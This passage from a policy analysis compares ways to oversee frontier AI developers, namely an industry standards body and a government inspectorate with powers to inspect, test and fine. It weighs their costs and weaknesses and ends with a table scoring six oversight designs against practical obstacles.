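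AI developers already have the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance but doesn't grade its members. In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He accepts that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

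Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit on everyone's speed could protect the leader. That is a reason not to let the leading companies write and enforce common standards alone, though not a reason to reject such standards. An industry body might also struggle to get evidence, since developers that fear leaks through a non-profit evaluator are unlikely to welcome a rival's engineers.

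### A public inspectorate

A government could instead employ the inspectors itself. A law would give them the right to enter a developer's offices, search its systems, test any model and interview staff. If they found a problem, they could fine the developer, order it to fix the problem or stop a release. Courts would hear appeals, and the legislature or an inspector general would review the inspectors' work.

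Money is not the main obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body might need hundreds of staff. If the inspectorate had 300, each costing $400,000 a year including equipment, it would cost $120 million a year. Split equally, that would be $20 million for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, or about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. If the companies paid through a compulsory levy, none could threaten to withdraw its share.

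Public pay scales are a bigger problem, because a government may be unable to offer a $400,000 salary even if it has the money. Political pressure is another problem. It could favour the industry, but an administration hostile to a particular company could also use inspections to harass it. A single agency might also apply the same mistaken test to every developer, while several private auditors would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

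The EU's AI Office comes closest to this design, though it doesn't station inspectors inside companies. Its power to appoint outside experts suggests a useful compromise, in which a public agency could choose, pay and protect a private team like METR's. The experts would remain outside the civil service, and the developer would no longer choose its own evaluator. The agency would still have to resist political pressure and know enough to recognize poor work.

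### The designs against the obstacles

In the table, "removed" means the obstacle would disappear if the design worked as planned. "Moved" means someone would still have to solve the problem elsewhere, and "unchanged" means the design does little about it. The entries are judgements and assume each design operates alone.

| Obstacle | Embedded evaluators | Graded private audits | Licensed verifiers | Accredited gatekeepers | Industry body | Public inspectorate |
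|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Reduced, while the invitation lasts | Reduced | Moved to the terms of the licence | Reduced | Moved to trust between rivals | Removed |
| Records of real use | Reduced, except customers' data | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced, within privacy law |
| Proof that the tested system is the one in use | Reduced | Reduced, and removed only at AAL-4 | Unchanged | Reduced, if certificates name a version and expire | Unchanged | Reduced |
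| Competence | Moved to a few overstretched teams | Moved to the accrediting body | Moved to the licensing agency | Moved to the accrediting authority | Reduced | Moved to public recruitment |
| Independence | Moved from fees to access | Reduced | Moved to the choice of verifier | Reduced | Moved from one company to the whole industry | Moved to politicians |
| Investigation after failures | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced, if members share reports | Removed |
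| Legal force | Unchanged | Moved to buyers and insurers | Removed, if buying oversight is compulsory | Removed, where the law requires a certificate | Unchanged | Removed |
| Tried or on paper | Tried since autumn 2026, by invitation | Lower levels partly tried, AAL-3 and AAL-4 on paper | On paper as a compulsory market for AI | Tried for products, on paper for frontier AI | Tried in other industries, on paper for AI inspections | Tried in other industries, partly tried for AI in the EU |
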